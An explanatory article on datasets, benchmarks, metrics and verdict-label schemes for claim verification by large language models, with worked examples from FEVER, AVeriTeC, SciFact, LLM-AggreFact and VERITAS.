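# Instruction-tuning datasets and benchmarks for claim verification by large language models

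## What does it mean to verify a claim, and how is a verifier scored?

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a statement is true, or whether a given piece of evidence supports it. Journalists do this by hand, and since the late 2010s researchers have also built software for it. Many recent systems use large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers often train such a model further on claims paired with correct answers. They then test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of claims whose answers people have already worked out. The training and benchmark claims often come from the same archives of published fact-checks, which is one reason high scores are hard to interpret.

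*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains about 4,500 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, including one that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of a person's recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. A system receives the claim, plus details such as who made it and when. It must return questions and answers backed by web pages, a verdict (supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence), and a short written justification.

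The correct verdict on the dandelion claim is "supported", which human annotators reached through several questions and a calculation. ChatGPT, which had no web access in this test, also returned "supported". As evidence it gave a statement by the US Department of Agriculture that puts the vitamin A figure at 338% and adds that this is higher than the claim. Anyone who checks only the verdict will count this answer as correct, although the department never made the statement and the figure does not match the claim.

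### Three tasks that share a name

In open verification, the system has to decide whether a claim is true of the world, and it has to find or recall the evidence itself. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) breaks the task into two steps. A retrieval method picks a set of passages from a large store such as Wikipedia, and a classifier then assigns a verdict based on them. A mistake at either step can lead to a wrong verdict, but a lucky guess can also hide the mistake.

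In grounded verification, the system receives a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim, without searching for evidence. *MiniCheck* (2024), a small model for this purpose, treats the task as a function M(D, c) that takes a document D and a claim c and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. With several documents, one that supports the claim is enough.

The paper's example uses an interview about airline delays. One speaker predicts that airlines will say both weather and labour problems are beyond their control. Another accepts that excuse for weather but not for labour. The claim to check is that airlines blame weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". It contains four smaller facts, and the whole claim counts as unsupported because the interview doesn't support one of them, that experts disagree about the weather. The verifier doesn't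 have to decide whether airlines can in fact control their labour problems.

The remaining task is called misinformation detection. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) give a model a social media post or news article with no evidence. The model has to label it real or fake and write a rationale, meaning the steps that lead to the label. It can draw on what it remembers and on how the text sounds.

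Wang and colleagues print several models' responses to a genuine article about coral bleaching, and the responses show how much a model's verdict can depend on how an article sounds. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B returned "real" because the article quoted experts and gave specific figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b returned "fake", partly because a figure of 99.7% looked extreme and the phrase "very very severe" looked informal. LonsRex-4B, which Wang and colleagues trained for the task, correctly returned "real", but its rationale dated the article's statistics to 2016–2017. The article compares the current bleaching with the record set in 2017.

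Zerong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification*, reserve "claim verification" for the grounded task and call the open one "fact checking", but note that other researchers use the terms interchangeably. Of the 316 papers they read, 198 dealt with the grounded task and 56 with the open one. They point out that adding a retrieval module to a grounded verifier makes a fact-checking system. That is a correct description of how to build one, but the combined system's verdict still means only that the retrieved documents support the claim. Such support establishes that the claim is true only when the documents are accurate and complete enough.

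### One claim, two correct answers

This difference arises in annotation. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a news story saying that nobody as young as the golfer Jack Nicklaus had worn a green jacket before he did in 1963, and that he had six by 1986. A model's summary credits him with six Masters wins. This is true, but it doesn't follow from the story, which never explains that a green jacket goes to the winner of the Masters. The correct verdict is therefore "supported" under open verification but "not enough evidence" under strict grounded verification.

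Ding and colleagues call such cases "Out-Dependent" and define them formally. Let D be the document, E the facts about the world outside it, and s the sentence. The sentence is Out-Dependent if D alone does not logically imply s, but D and E together do. On average, about 9% of the sentences in their 2,044-sentence benchmark of model-written summaries fell into this category. Careful annotators can disagree about these sentences if, for example, one knows golf and the other does not.

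The two tasks can also give different results when a claim is true but its source doesn't support it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) tests descriptions of places that models write from a factual brief, and it scores the source of each statement separately from its correctness. A neighbourhood name that is missing from the brief but right for the coordinates counts as correct recall. If the brief conflicts with the real world, the brief takes precedence, so a true statement about the city can still count as a hallucination.

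Some researchers use a grounded verdict as a stand-in for truth. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), for example, treats a statement as factual when a particular Wikipedia page entails it. The paper lists as a limitation that a model may produce correct statements that the page doesn't contain.

### What instruction tuning does

Instruction tuning further trains a language model on pairs of written instructions and desired responses. For claim verification, the instruction usually comes with an input containing the claim and any evidence. The example below adapts the prompt of *Veri-R1* (2025), a claim verifier, to the Nicklaus claim.

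| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Check the claim step by step against the numbered evidence. Answer SUPPORT if the evidence agrees with the claim and is enough to confirm it, REFUTE if it contradicts the claim and is enough to disprove it, and NOT ENOUGH INFO if it settles nothing. List the evidence you relied on. |
| Input | Claim: Jack Nicklaus has won the Masters Tournament six times. Evidence e1: Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. Evidence e2: The winner of the Masters Tournament receives a green jacket. |
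| Target response | Label: SUPPORT. Evidence: e1, e2. |

If e2 is missing, the correct target becomes NOT ENOUGH INFO, even though the facts about Nicklaus haven't changed. The wording of the instruction therefore matters a lot. *DecomposeRL* (2026) verifies a claim by posing questions about its parts, and its prompt restricts the model to the evidence document when answering them. But the prompt defines "Supported" as both factually accurate and well supported by the evidence. Without e2, the Nicklaus claim is accurate but not well supported.

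Training works on probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces, or tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the input and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, so as to make the target responses more probable. Wang and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

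L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P_θ(E, y | x)

where N is the number of training examples, x the claim, E the rationale and y the verdict. Suppose the target is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss on that example is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

This formula has no term for truth or evidence, so any pattern in x that makes the target easier to predict will lower the loss, whether it is a contradiction between claim and source or a phrase that happens to be common in false claims. The training data determine which of these patterns the model learns.

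### Accuracy and its alternatives

Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the correct verdict. It is easy to understand, but it misleads badly when one verdict is much more common than the others. This is normal for fact-checked claims, because journalists mostly choose false or misleading ones to check.

The other common measures start with counts for one label at a time. For the label "refuted", let TP be the number of refuted claims that the system labels refuted, FP the number of other claims that it labels refuted, and FN the number of refuted claims that it misses.

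- Precision = TP / (TP + FP): of the claims that the system labels refuted, the share that really are.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN): of the claims that really are refuted, the share that the system finds.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. *MiniCheck* uses balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls on the two labels.

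*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) starts with 2,795 AVeriTeC claims that have a supported or refuted verdict and keeps the 2,554 in which software found a named person, place or other entity. Of these, 1,735 are refuted and 819 supported, so a program that ignored its input and always answered "refuted" would be right about 68% of the time.

- Accuracy: 1,735 / 2,554 = 0.679.
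- Refuted: precision is also 1,735 / 2,554 = 0.679, and recall is 1,735 / 1,735 = 1. F1 = 2 × 0.679 × 1 / (0.679 + 1) = 0.809.
- Supported: the program never gives this answer, so TP = 0 and recall is 0. Precision would be 0 / 0, which by convention counts as 0. F1 = 0.
- Macro-F1: (0.809 + 0) / 2 = 0.405.
- Balanced accuracy: (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

So a program can get more than two thirds of the claims right without reading them. Lu and Setiawan also ran a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on the same claims without any evidence. Its recall was 0.421 on supported claims and 0.846 on refuted ones, and the remaining figures can be calculated from these. The table also includes the expected result of tossing a coin for each claim.

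| Measure | Always "refuted" | Coin toss | Qwen3-14B, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.679 | 0.500 | 0.710 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.634 |
| F1, refuted | 0.809 | 0.576 | 0.798 |
| F1, supported | 0 | 0.391 | 0.482 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.405 | 0.483 | 0.640 |

The model's accuracy is only three points higher than the constant answer's, and its F1 on refuted claims is slightly lower. Its lead on macro-F1 is much larger because it finds some of the supported claims. But the coin flip also beats the constant answer on macro-F1. Neglecting a label lowers the score, and a system can avoid that by guessing at random.

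The score a verifier can get by always giving the most common label depends on the dataset. If there are K labels and the most common one covers a share p of the claims, this constant answer has a macro-F1 of 2p / (K(1 + p)). AVeriTeC's full test set has four labels and 62.0% refuted claims, so the constant answer scores 62% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.19. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.39 for ChatGPT on AVeriTeC, the average of 0.62 on supported, 0.71 on refuted, 0.02 on conflicting evidence and 0.20 on not enough evidence. The last two labels carry half the weight in that average, though they cover only about an eighth of the test claims.

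Published accuracies also need to be compared with the score from always giving the most common label. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 53.2% for GPT-4o without evidence on AVeriTeC's development set. This is well above the 25% expected from guessing uniformly among the four labels, but always answering "refuted" would score 61.0%, the share of refuted claims in the set. GPT-4o may still have known something about the claims, because a model that answers "not enough evidence" when it has no evidence will lose points here for what looks like sensible behaviour.

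### What a score would have to rule out

A verifier should at least outscore a baseline that gives every claim the same verdict. Qwen3-14B did so without seeing any evidence, so a model can reach correct verdicts without checking sources.

Tuning does not remove the problem. *FactLLaMA* (Cheung and Lam, 2023) tuned a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta on fact-checked claims to output their verdicts. On RAWFC, a set of claims from the website Snopes, F1 rose from 0.264 before tuning to 0.538 after tuning on the claims alone. Adding search results to the input raised it to 0.557, so more than nine tenths of the improvement came without any search results. Some of that improvement may reflect knowledge the model already had and learned to express in the right format, and some may reflect the typical wording of false claims, but the F1 score does not show how much comes from each.

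Memory is harder to exclude, because a correct answer looks the same whether the model remembered it or checked the claim. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, after the laboratory hypothesis began to attract serious attention. A model given the claim today may weigh what was known in April 2020, or it may recall how the dispute developed. Search can introduce the same hindsight by returning pages published after the claim.

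A score is evidence of verification ability only if the model could not have earned it by giving the same answer every time, using cues in the wording, remembering outcomes or finding the verdict already stated in the evidence. The benchmark's labels also have to be right, since a system that matches a wrong label gets credit for an error. A more direct test for the grounded task, using the Nicklaus example, is to remove the sentence about the green jacket and see whether the verdict changes. A model that still answers SUPPORT is right about the golf but has not checked the claim against the document.

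## Where do the claims and the evidence come from?

How a benchmark was built largely determines whether a system can score well by guessing, remembering or picking up cues. Zerong and colleagues found 65 new claim-verification datasets in the 198 studies they surveyed, and they describe three ways of making one. Researchers collect claims people have actually made, write claims from a text such as a Wikipedia article, or clean, translate or extend an existing dataset. Each method affects the data, for example by producing a surplus of false claims or guaranteeing that evidence exists. Of the 65 datasets, 33 have more than 10,000 entries and 50 are only in English.

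### Claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia

Many later datasets follow the method of *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Each annotator received a random sentence from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote claims about the subject of that page, with one fact per claim. Annotators could also read the opening sentences of the pages that the sentence linked to. This let them write more than paraphrases of a single sentence, which would have been too easy to check, without freely using general knowledge, which would have produced claims that could not be settled using Wikipedia.

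The annotators then altered their own claims. They could paraphrase a claim, negate it, make it more general or more specific, or replace a name or relation with a similar or dissimilar one. These changes produced the false claims. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", which a model could learn to treat as a sign of falsehood. Thorne and colleagues therefore changed the interface to highlight altered claims that contained the word.

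In a separate labelling step, annotators who knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence, decided whether Wikipedia supported or refuted it and marked the sentences that showed this. If they could not settle the claim from Wikipedia, they chose "not enough evidence". Fifty annotators produced the finished dataset of 185,445 claims.

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as κ (kappa), which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

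κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed share of matching labels and P_e the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Five people labelled each of 7,506 FEVER claims, and their κ was 0.68. Thorne and colleagues also asked expert annotators to search the whole of Wikipedia, without a time limit, for evidence on 1% of the claims. The ordinary annotators had marked only 72% of the sentences that the experts found. A supported or refuted verdict counts as correct only if the system also returns evidence that the annotators marked, so a system that finds a valid sentence they overlooked can be marked wrong.

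FEVER claims are short, at 9.4 tokens on average, and about 88% of them need evidence from only one page. Every claim labelled supported or refuted has evidence in Wikipedia, because an annotator found it there. Claims labelled "not enough evidence" come with none, so to train a classifier on them, Thorne and colleagues had to supply a sentence either from a similar page or chosen at random. A model trained on random sentences may learn to detect that a sentence is off-topic, which is much easier than detecting that a relevant sentence is not enough evidence.

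Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) built *HoVer* to include claims that need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. They started from HotpotQA, whose questions each require two articles, and had annotators rewrite the questions and answers as statements. One statement says that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006, in a NASCAR series. An annotator then replaced the driver's name with a description from another article, the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season. In a further step, the car's name was replaced with a description of it as the model that Trevor Bayne drives. A system has to identify both the driver and the car before it can check the claim.

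The false claims came from changes like those used in FEVER, some of them automatic. Jiang and colleagues knew about the problem with "not" and chose the negated two-article claims so that 60% had no explicit negation word. Five annotators labelled each claim from the supplied evidence. Jiang and colleagues kept a claim only if at least three annotators agreed, which left 26,171 claims, with a κ of 0.63. They also merged "refuted" and "not enough evidence" into "not supported", because annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. In a check of 100 claims, another annotator matched 63% of the original labels and 90% of the merged ones.

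This construction makes search hard and the wording of the claims unnatural. A keyword search that returned 100 articles per claim found all the necessary ones for 80% of two-article claims, 39% of three-article claims and 15% of four-article claims. The training data also have an accidental pattern in which 72% of the two-article claims are supported but only 41% of the four-article claims, which are longer. A model could learn from this that short claims tend to be true, but that would not help it on the development set, where the corresponding shares are 46% and 49%.

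### Claims that fact-checkers chose

Fact-checking websites offer real claims with verdicts from professionals. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements that the American site PolitiFact had rated, mostly from 2007 to 2016. The dataset, LIAR, keeps six ratings from "pants on fire" to "true", along with details such as the speaker's party and past ratings. Wang reread the site's reports on 200 statements to check whether the rulings seemed right, and reports agreement of κ = 0.82. Two fact-checkers working separately might agree less often, since each would have to find their own evidence.

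Wang's classifiers used the statement and sometimes the speaker's details, but no evidence. The best one reached 27.4% accuracy, against 20.8% for always giving the most common rating. The speaker's past ratings include the rating of the statement under test, so researchers have to subtract that rating before using the rest.

Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019), in *MultiFC*, added evidence to this kind of data. They crawled 43,837 claims and kept 34,918, from 26 English-language sites, after cleaning the data and dropping rare labels. They entered each claim word for word into Google and saved the top ten results. This takes little work, but nobody checked whether the pages were relevant to the claim or justified the verdict. Snopes, a fact-checking site, was the most common source after Wikipedia, so some of the evidence may contain the verdict. Augenstein and colleagues also kept the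 sites' own 165 labels because they saw no reliable way to map ratings such as "grass roots movement!" onto a common scale.

For AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues started with 8,000 fact-checking articles and removed 537 duplicates and 802 articles that had dead links or were behind a paywall. They had 25 annotators from the company Appen collect the evidence, and no annotator worked on the same claim twice.

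1. Claim normalisation. An annotator reads the article and extracts its main claim, splitting it if it has independent parts. The wording stays close to the original, but the annotator adds whatever a reader would need to understand it. "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" becomes a claim about Nigeria, because the speaker was a Nigerian presidential candidate. The annotator also records the speaker, publisher, date and place, and translates the fact-checker's ruling into one of AVeriTeC's four labels.
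2. Questions and answers. A new annotator breaks the article's reasoning into questions and answers each from a web page. The article itself doesn't count as evidence, but the pages it links to do. If they are not enough, the annotator can use a Google search that is limited to pages from before the claim. The annotator then gives a provisional verdict, which may differ from the fact-checker's.
3. Verdict and justification. Another annotator, who has not seen the article, reads only the claim with its questions and answers, gives a verdict, and writes a short justification. If this verdict matches the provisional one, the claim is finished.
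4. Second round. If the verdicts differ, new annotators repeat steps 2 and 3. If the verdicts still differ after that, the claim is thrown out.

The resulting dataset has 4,568 claims, with an average of 2.6 questions each. Between 24% and 28% of the claims in each part of the dataset needed the second round. Step 3 tests the evidence, because an annotator who hasn't read the article can reach the right verdict only if the answers contain enough information or common sense supplies what is missing. The instructions allow some use of common sense. For example, if the claim is that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence puts the figure at 33% on 31 January, the annotator may argue in the justification that such a jump in one day is unlikely.

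To measure agreement, new annotators repeated the work from step 2 onwards on 100 claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report a κ of 0.619, using a formula that sets chance agreement at one in four because there are four labels. This means the verdicts matched on about 71% of the claims (0.619 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.714). FEVER uses Fleiss' κ, which estimates chance agreement from how often annotators use each label, so chance agreement is higher when most claims are refuted. AVeriTeC's Fleiss' κ is 0.503, compared with 0.68 for FEVER. The AVeriTeC annotators had a harder job because they had to gather evidence from the open web.

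A system also has to come up with its own questions, whereas the annotators took theirs from a journalist's finished investigation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 development claims and found that Google returned useful evidence for only 9 when the search used the claim and a model's questions, but would have done so for 16 with the annotators' questions. They also released a store of roughly 1,000 web articles per claim, which *ClaimCheck* describes as a way to support offline search, so systems that use it do not have to search the whole web.

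V, Anand and colleagues (2024) built *QuanTemp* from claims with numbers and dates, such as the claim that a Republican tax plan would raise taxes by an average of $794 for American families earning $86,000. They began with 278,636 fact-checks, kept the 139,926 in English, and used a program to find claims with more than one quantity. This left 15,514 claims from 45 organisations. The program was about 95% accurate on a sample of 1,000.

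The evidence in QuanTemp comes from Google searches for each claim and for questions that a language model derived from it, with results from more than 150 fact-checking sites removed. The collection has 423,320 snippets. The filter deals with the most obvious leak in MultiFC, but a search engine's ranking still determines which evidence is linked to each claim. In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on such loosely supervised searches. Their successor dataset, QuanTemp++, includes relevant evidence for each claim.

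### What fact-checkers' choices do to the data

To correct for journalists' preference for false or misleading claims, Schlichtkrull and colleagues took every claim from a two-year period that fact-checkers had rated true, but only a random sample of the rest. Even so, 57% of their training claims are refuted, so the archive they drew from must contain an even higher share of false claims. QuanTemp is 58% false and 19% true, and the rest is labelled "conflicting". LIAR is more balanced, with at least 48% of its statements given one of the three more favourable ratings. The share of false claims therefore depends on which organisations a dataset draws from and how it groups their ratings.

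A benchmark's surplus of false claims can make a verifier's "refuted" verdicts look more reliable than they would be elsewhere. Suppose that a verifier correctly labels 80% of false claims and 80% of true ones. In a benchmark of 100 claims, 60 of them false, it labels 48 false claims and 8 true ones as refuted, so 86% of its "refuted" verdicts are right. In a set of 100 ordinary social media posts, 10 of them false, it labels 8 false posts and 18 true ones as refuted, so only 31% of those verdicts are right, although its accuracy is still 80%.

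Fact-checkers also prefer claims that they can settle. Only 6% to 9% of AVeriTeC's claims have the label "not enough evidence", and V and colleagues left fact-checks with unclear labels out of QuanTemp. A new rumour may have no useful evidence online yet, and these datasets contain few examples of what a system should do in that case. The datasets also cover places unevenly. Annotators chose the United States as the most relevant location for 1,937 of AVeriTeC's 4,568 claims, and India, the second most common, for 536.

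### Claims from research papers

Crowd workers can't easily judge biomedical claims, so Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, used people with scientific training to build SciFact, a set of 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts. The writers based the claims on sentences in which one paper cites another. They didn't see the cited paper's abstract, so they couldn't copy its wording. They included 15 life-science undergraduates, four graduate students and four experts in scientific language processing.

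Citations normally agree with the papers they cite, so this method produces hardly any false claims. An expert in language processing therefore wrote false claims by negating existing ones, while avoiding obvious words such as "not". Other annotators compared each claim with the cited abstract, labelled the pair, and marked the sentences that justified the label. They found evidence in 63% of the abstracts. A second person independently labelled 232 pairs, with an agreement of κ = 0.75. The task was narrower than AVeriTeC's because the annotators read a single abstract and did not have to search for evidence.

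Wadden and colleagues call SciFact's claims natural, while Schlichtkrull and colleagues list the dataset as synthetic. Both descriptions are partly right, because the supported claims restate what scientists wrote and the refuted ones reverse it. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) describes HealthVer's claims about COVID-19 as more challenging than SciFact's and notes that even the contradicted ones come from the real world.

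Unlike the wider literature, SciFact also has no claims that one abstract supports and another refutes. When Wadden and colleagues ran their system on claims about COVID-19, they found papers on both sides of the claim that the virus cannot thrive in warmer climates. Deciding which side is right would take a systematic review by a team of experts, so the task in SciFact is only to judge whether a given abstract supports or refutes a claim. Searching SciFact's 5,183 abstracts is also easier than searching the whole literature, and a successor, SciFact-Open, uses 500,000 documents.

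### Sentences that language models wrote

People who use a language model to summarise a report want to know whether the summary is faithful to the report. The natural test material for this grounded task is text that models have already produced. *MiniCheck* combines ten existing datasets, in which people had compared sentences with a document, into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Models wrote the sentences in every dataset except WiCE, which uses sentences by Wikipedia's editors.

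| Dataset | What people checked | Test claims | Average document length (words) | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 563 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries | 558 | 370 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 922 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 772 | 915 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with cited sources | 358 | 1,683 | 69% |
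| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 103 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 1,841 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from model answers | 1,566 | 100 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 506 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 380 | 41% |

The benchmark includes only datasets whose errors are genuine. It excludes HaluEval and SummEdits because their makers instructed models to insert mistakes. It also excludes FActScore, a set of model-written biographies, because its annotators might have consulted different articles from the ones a system would retrieve. The benchmark has only two labels, and a partly supported sentence counts as unsupported.

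The share of unsupported sentences ranges from 10% to 77% across the datasets and is highest in the two with the shortest documents. A model could learn to answer "unsupported" whenever the document is short. *MiniCheck* guards against this by calculating balanced accuracy for each dataset and then averaging the ten results, so giving the same answer throughout a dataset scores 50%. The averaging also gives WiCE's 358 claims the same total weight as ExpertQA's 3,702.

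*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that many examples in LLM-AggreFact require little reasoning. The paper studied explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave for its verdicts on 30,400 examples from the benchmark's development set. Most described finding a passage that matched the claim. Combining several sentences was much less common, though about half of the AggreFact-CNN examples required it, and checking a claim step by step was rare. To illustrate the danger, the paper describes a document that gives the boiling point of water as 212°F and a claim that gives it as 100°C. The seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck classified the claim as unsupported.

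The reported figures probably overstate how easy the benchmark is, because they exclude the examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the benchmark's label, about 21% of the total. Some of those labels may be wrong, but in other cases the model must have misjudged a hard claim.

Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) built *CoverBench* from nine datasets, on subjects such as finance, law and biomedicine, to get claims that need calculation, several steps or specialist knowledge to check. Five of the datasets consist of questions with correct answers, which are easy to rewrite as true claims. To get false claims, they put the same questions to three language models and kept the wrong answers. These false claims are likely to be hard to spot, because a model has already made the same mistake.

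This gave them about 7,000 examples, which they cut to 733. They showed two models each claim without its document and favoured claims that both got wrong, because a correct answer without the document could come only from luck, a cue in the wording or memory. They also favoured claims on which the two models disagreed. Simply keeping the examples that models got wrong would also have collected those with wrong labels. The filter removed at least one cue, which was that negation tended to go with the "unsupported" label in claims from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset.

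The documents in CoverBench average 3,500 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested in 2024, reached a macro-F1 of 68.9, and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as guessing. The models that helped choose the examples can't be scored fairly on them, and the careful selection left only 733 claims. At that size, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way, so a gap of a point or two between models may be due to chance.

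## What does a verdict label stand for?

The datasets described so far each have between two and 165 verdict labels, and similar labels can mean different things. A label may describe how a claim relates to a set of evidence, whether the claim is true, or how misleading it is. Most of the 65 datasets that Zerong and colleagues surveyed have three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. Seventeen have only true and false, and the others add labels such as "partially supported" or "misleading".

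### The main schemes

Grounded benchmarks such as LLM-AggreFact have only "supported" (or "attributable") and "unsupported", which includes partly supported claims.

FEVER's three labels record whether annotators found evidence in Wikipedia that supports a claim, evidence that contradicts it, or neither. AVeriTeC applies these labels to evidence from the web and adds "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers both claims on which sources disagree and accurate claims that mislead by leaving out context. *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims* (Chungkham, 2025) instead uses "conflicting" for claims whose parts lead to opposite verdicts.

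PolitiFact's ratings describe the statement itself and do not refer to a particular set of evidence. *FACT5* (Chowdhury, Fang and Muresan, 2025) maps these ratings and those of other fact-checkers onto a five-point scale.

| PolitiFact rating | Meaning | FACT5 label | Washington Post equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | True (5) | Geppetto Checkmark |
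| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | Mostly true (4) | One Pinocchio |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but leaves out important details or takes things out of context | Half true (3) | Two Pinocchios |
| Mostly false | Contains some truth, but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression | Mostly false (2) | Three Pinocchios |
| False | Not accurate | False (1) | Four Pinocchios |
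| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | False (1) | Four Pinocchios |

LIAR keeps all six ratings but uses an older name, "barely true", for "mostly false".

The scale's definitions combine accuracy with completeness, although its labels look like degrees of one quantity. A "mostly true" statement is as accurate as a "true" one but less complete. A "pants on fire" statement differs from a "false" one in being ridiculous, which has little to do with accuracy or completeness.

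FACT5 contains 150 statements that fact-checkers rated between January 2024 and January 2025, 42 of them false and 27 with each of the other four labels. Chowdhury and colleagues score a system by its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the number for its rating and the number for the correct one. Rating a false statement "mostly false" gives a squared error of 1 and rating it "mostly true" gives 9, whereas both mistakes lower accuracy equally. Using these distances means assuming that neighbouring ratings are equally far apart, which PolitiFact's definitions don't guarantee.

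### One claim under each scheme

Suppose a mayor claims that a new bus lane cut journey times by 20%. A transport authority's report shows that journey times fell by 20% at rush hour but by only 4% over the whole day. The table applies each scheme to this claim, first with the full report and then with a document that gives only the lane's opening date.

| Scheme | With the full report | With only the opening date |
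|---|---|---|
| Two labels | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| FEVER | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
| AVeriTeC | Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | Not enough evidence |
| PolitiFact and LIAR | Half true | No rating |
| FACT5 | Half true (3) | No correct label, though a model may answer "unverifiable" |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. FEVER has no label for partial truth, so an annotator has to decide whether the mayor meant all journeys, in which case the claim is refuted, or rush-hour journeys, in which case it is supported.

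The buses are equally fast in both columns. "Not enough evidence" describes what somebody has found so far and can become out of date once somebody finds the report, whereas "false" describes the buses and would still be correct if the report were lost. An unverifiable claim therefore has no position between true and false, so Chowdhury and colleagues leave "unverifiable" answers out of the mean squared error.

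"Refuted" sounds like "false", but it also depends on the evidence. Zerong and colleagues discuss the claim that health benefits increase with the duration of exercise. In one sentence of evidence, 150 minutes of activity a week reduces mortality by 9%. In another, less than 150 minutes reduces the risk of death by 34%. Each sentence partially supports the claim, because exercise helps in both. Together they refute it, because the longer duration brings the smaller benefit. Someone who had found only one of the sentences would have been correct, under the same scheme, to choose a different label.

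### What merging removes

Two-label schemes merge "refuted" with "not enough evidence". If a summary of the transport report gives the rush-hour improvement as 40%, the report contradicts it and somebody needs to correct the figure. If the summary adds that the lane is red, the report doesn't mention the colour, but the statement may well be true. Both sentences are labelled "unsupported", so a reader can't tell from the label which one the report contradicts. That matters to a reader who wants to know which statements are wrong, but not to one who only wants the summary to stick to the report.

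Researchers also merge labels when they combine datasets. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 datasets and converted the labels of 45 of them to true, false, mixed and unknown. "Mostly true" becomes true, "mostly false" becomes false, and partly true claims become mixed. "Unknown" covers unproven claims, unrelated claims, and claims whose labels contain no information about truth. Thibault and colleagues acknowledge that the shared labels lose some detail and advise users to consider which labels suit their purpose.

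The conversion can also change scores. If FACT5's statements were converted this way, the 42 false and 27 mostly false ones would form a single class of 69. A program that always answered "false" would then be right 46% of the time, up from 28%. Accuracies on the original and merged labels are therefore not comparable.

### Separate scores for separate properties

Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *VERITAS* that nearly all fact-checking benchmarks combine independent properties of a claim into one label. In an example from Thibault and colleagues, PolitiFact marked a statement false because it came with a fake video. The LIAR-New dataset contains the statement but doesn't mention the video, and the statement on its own would be true. A model that judges only the text it received and answers "true" is therefore marked wrong.

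VERITAS is a collection of 25,000 fact-checked claims, many with images or videos, which Rothermel and colleagues extend every quarter. Its scheme scores four properties in order:

1. Media authenticity: whether the image or video is genuine or fabricated.
2. Media contextualisation: whether the claim presents the image or video correctly.
3. Veracity: whether the text of the claim is true.
4. Context coverage: whether the claim avoids giving a false impression by leaving something out.

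Each score runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means that there is not enough information. Scores below −1/3 count as negative and scores above 1/3 as positive. The main score, integrity, is the lowest of three properties:

integrity = min(contextualisation, veracity, context coverage)

The formula does not include authenticity, so a fabricated image does not lower a claim's integrity if the claim correctly presents it as fabricated. The assessment stops after a clearly negative score for contextualisation or veracity, because the remaining properties could hardly change the result.

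The scheme handles the mayor's claim well. A rater who accepts that 20% is accurate for the rush hour would give it a high score for veracity and a low one for context coverage. A rater who thinks the mayor meant all journeys would give it a low score for veracity and would not score context coverage. The claim has low integrity in both cases, and the separate scores show why.

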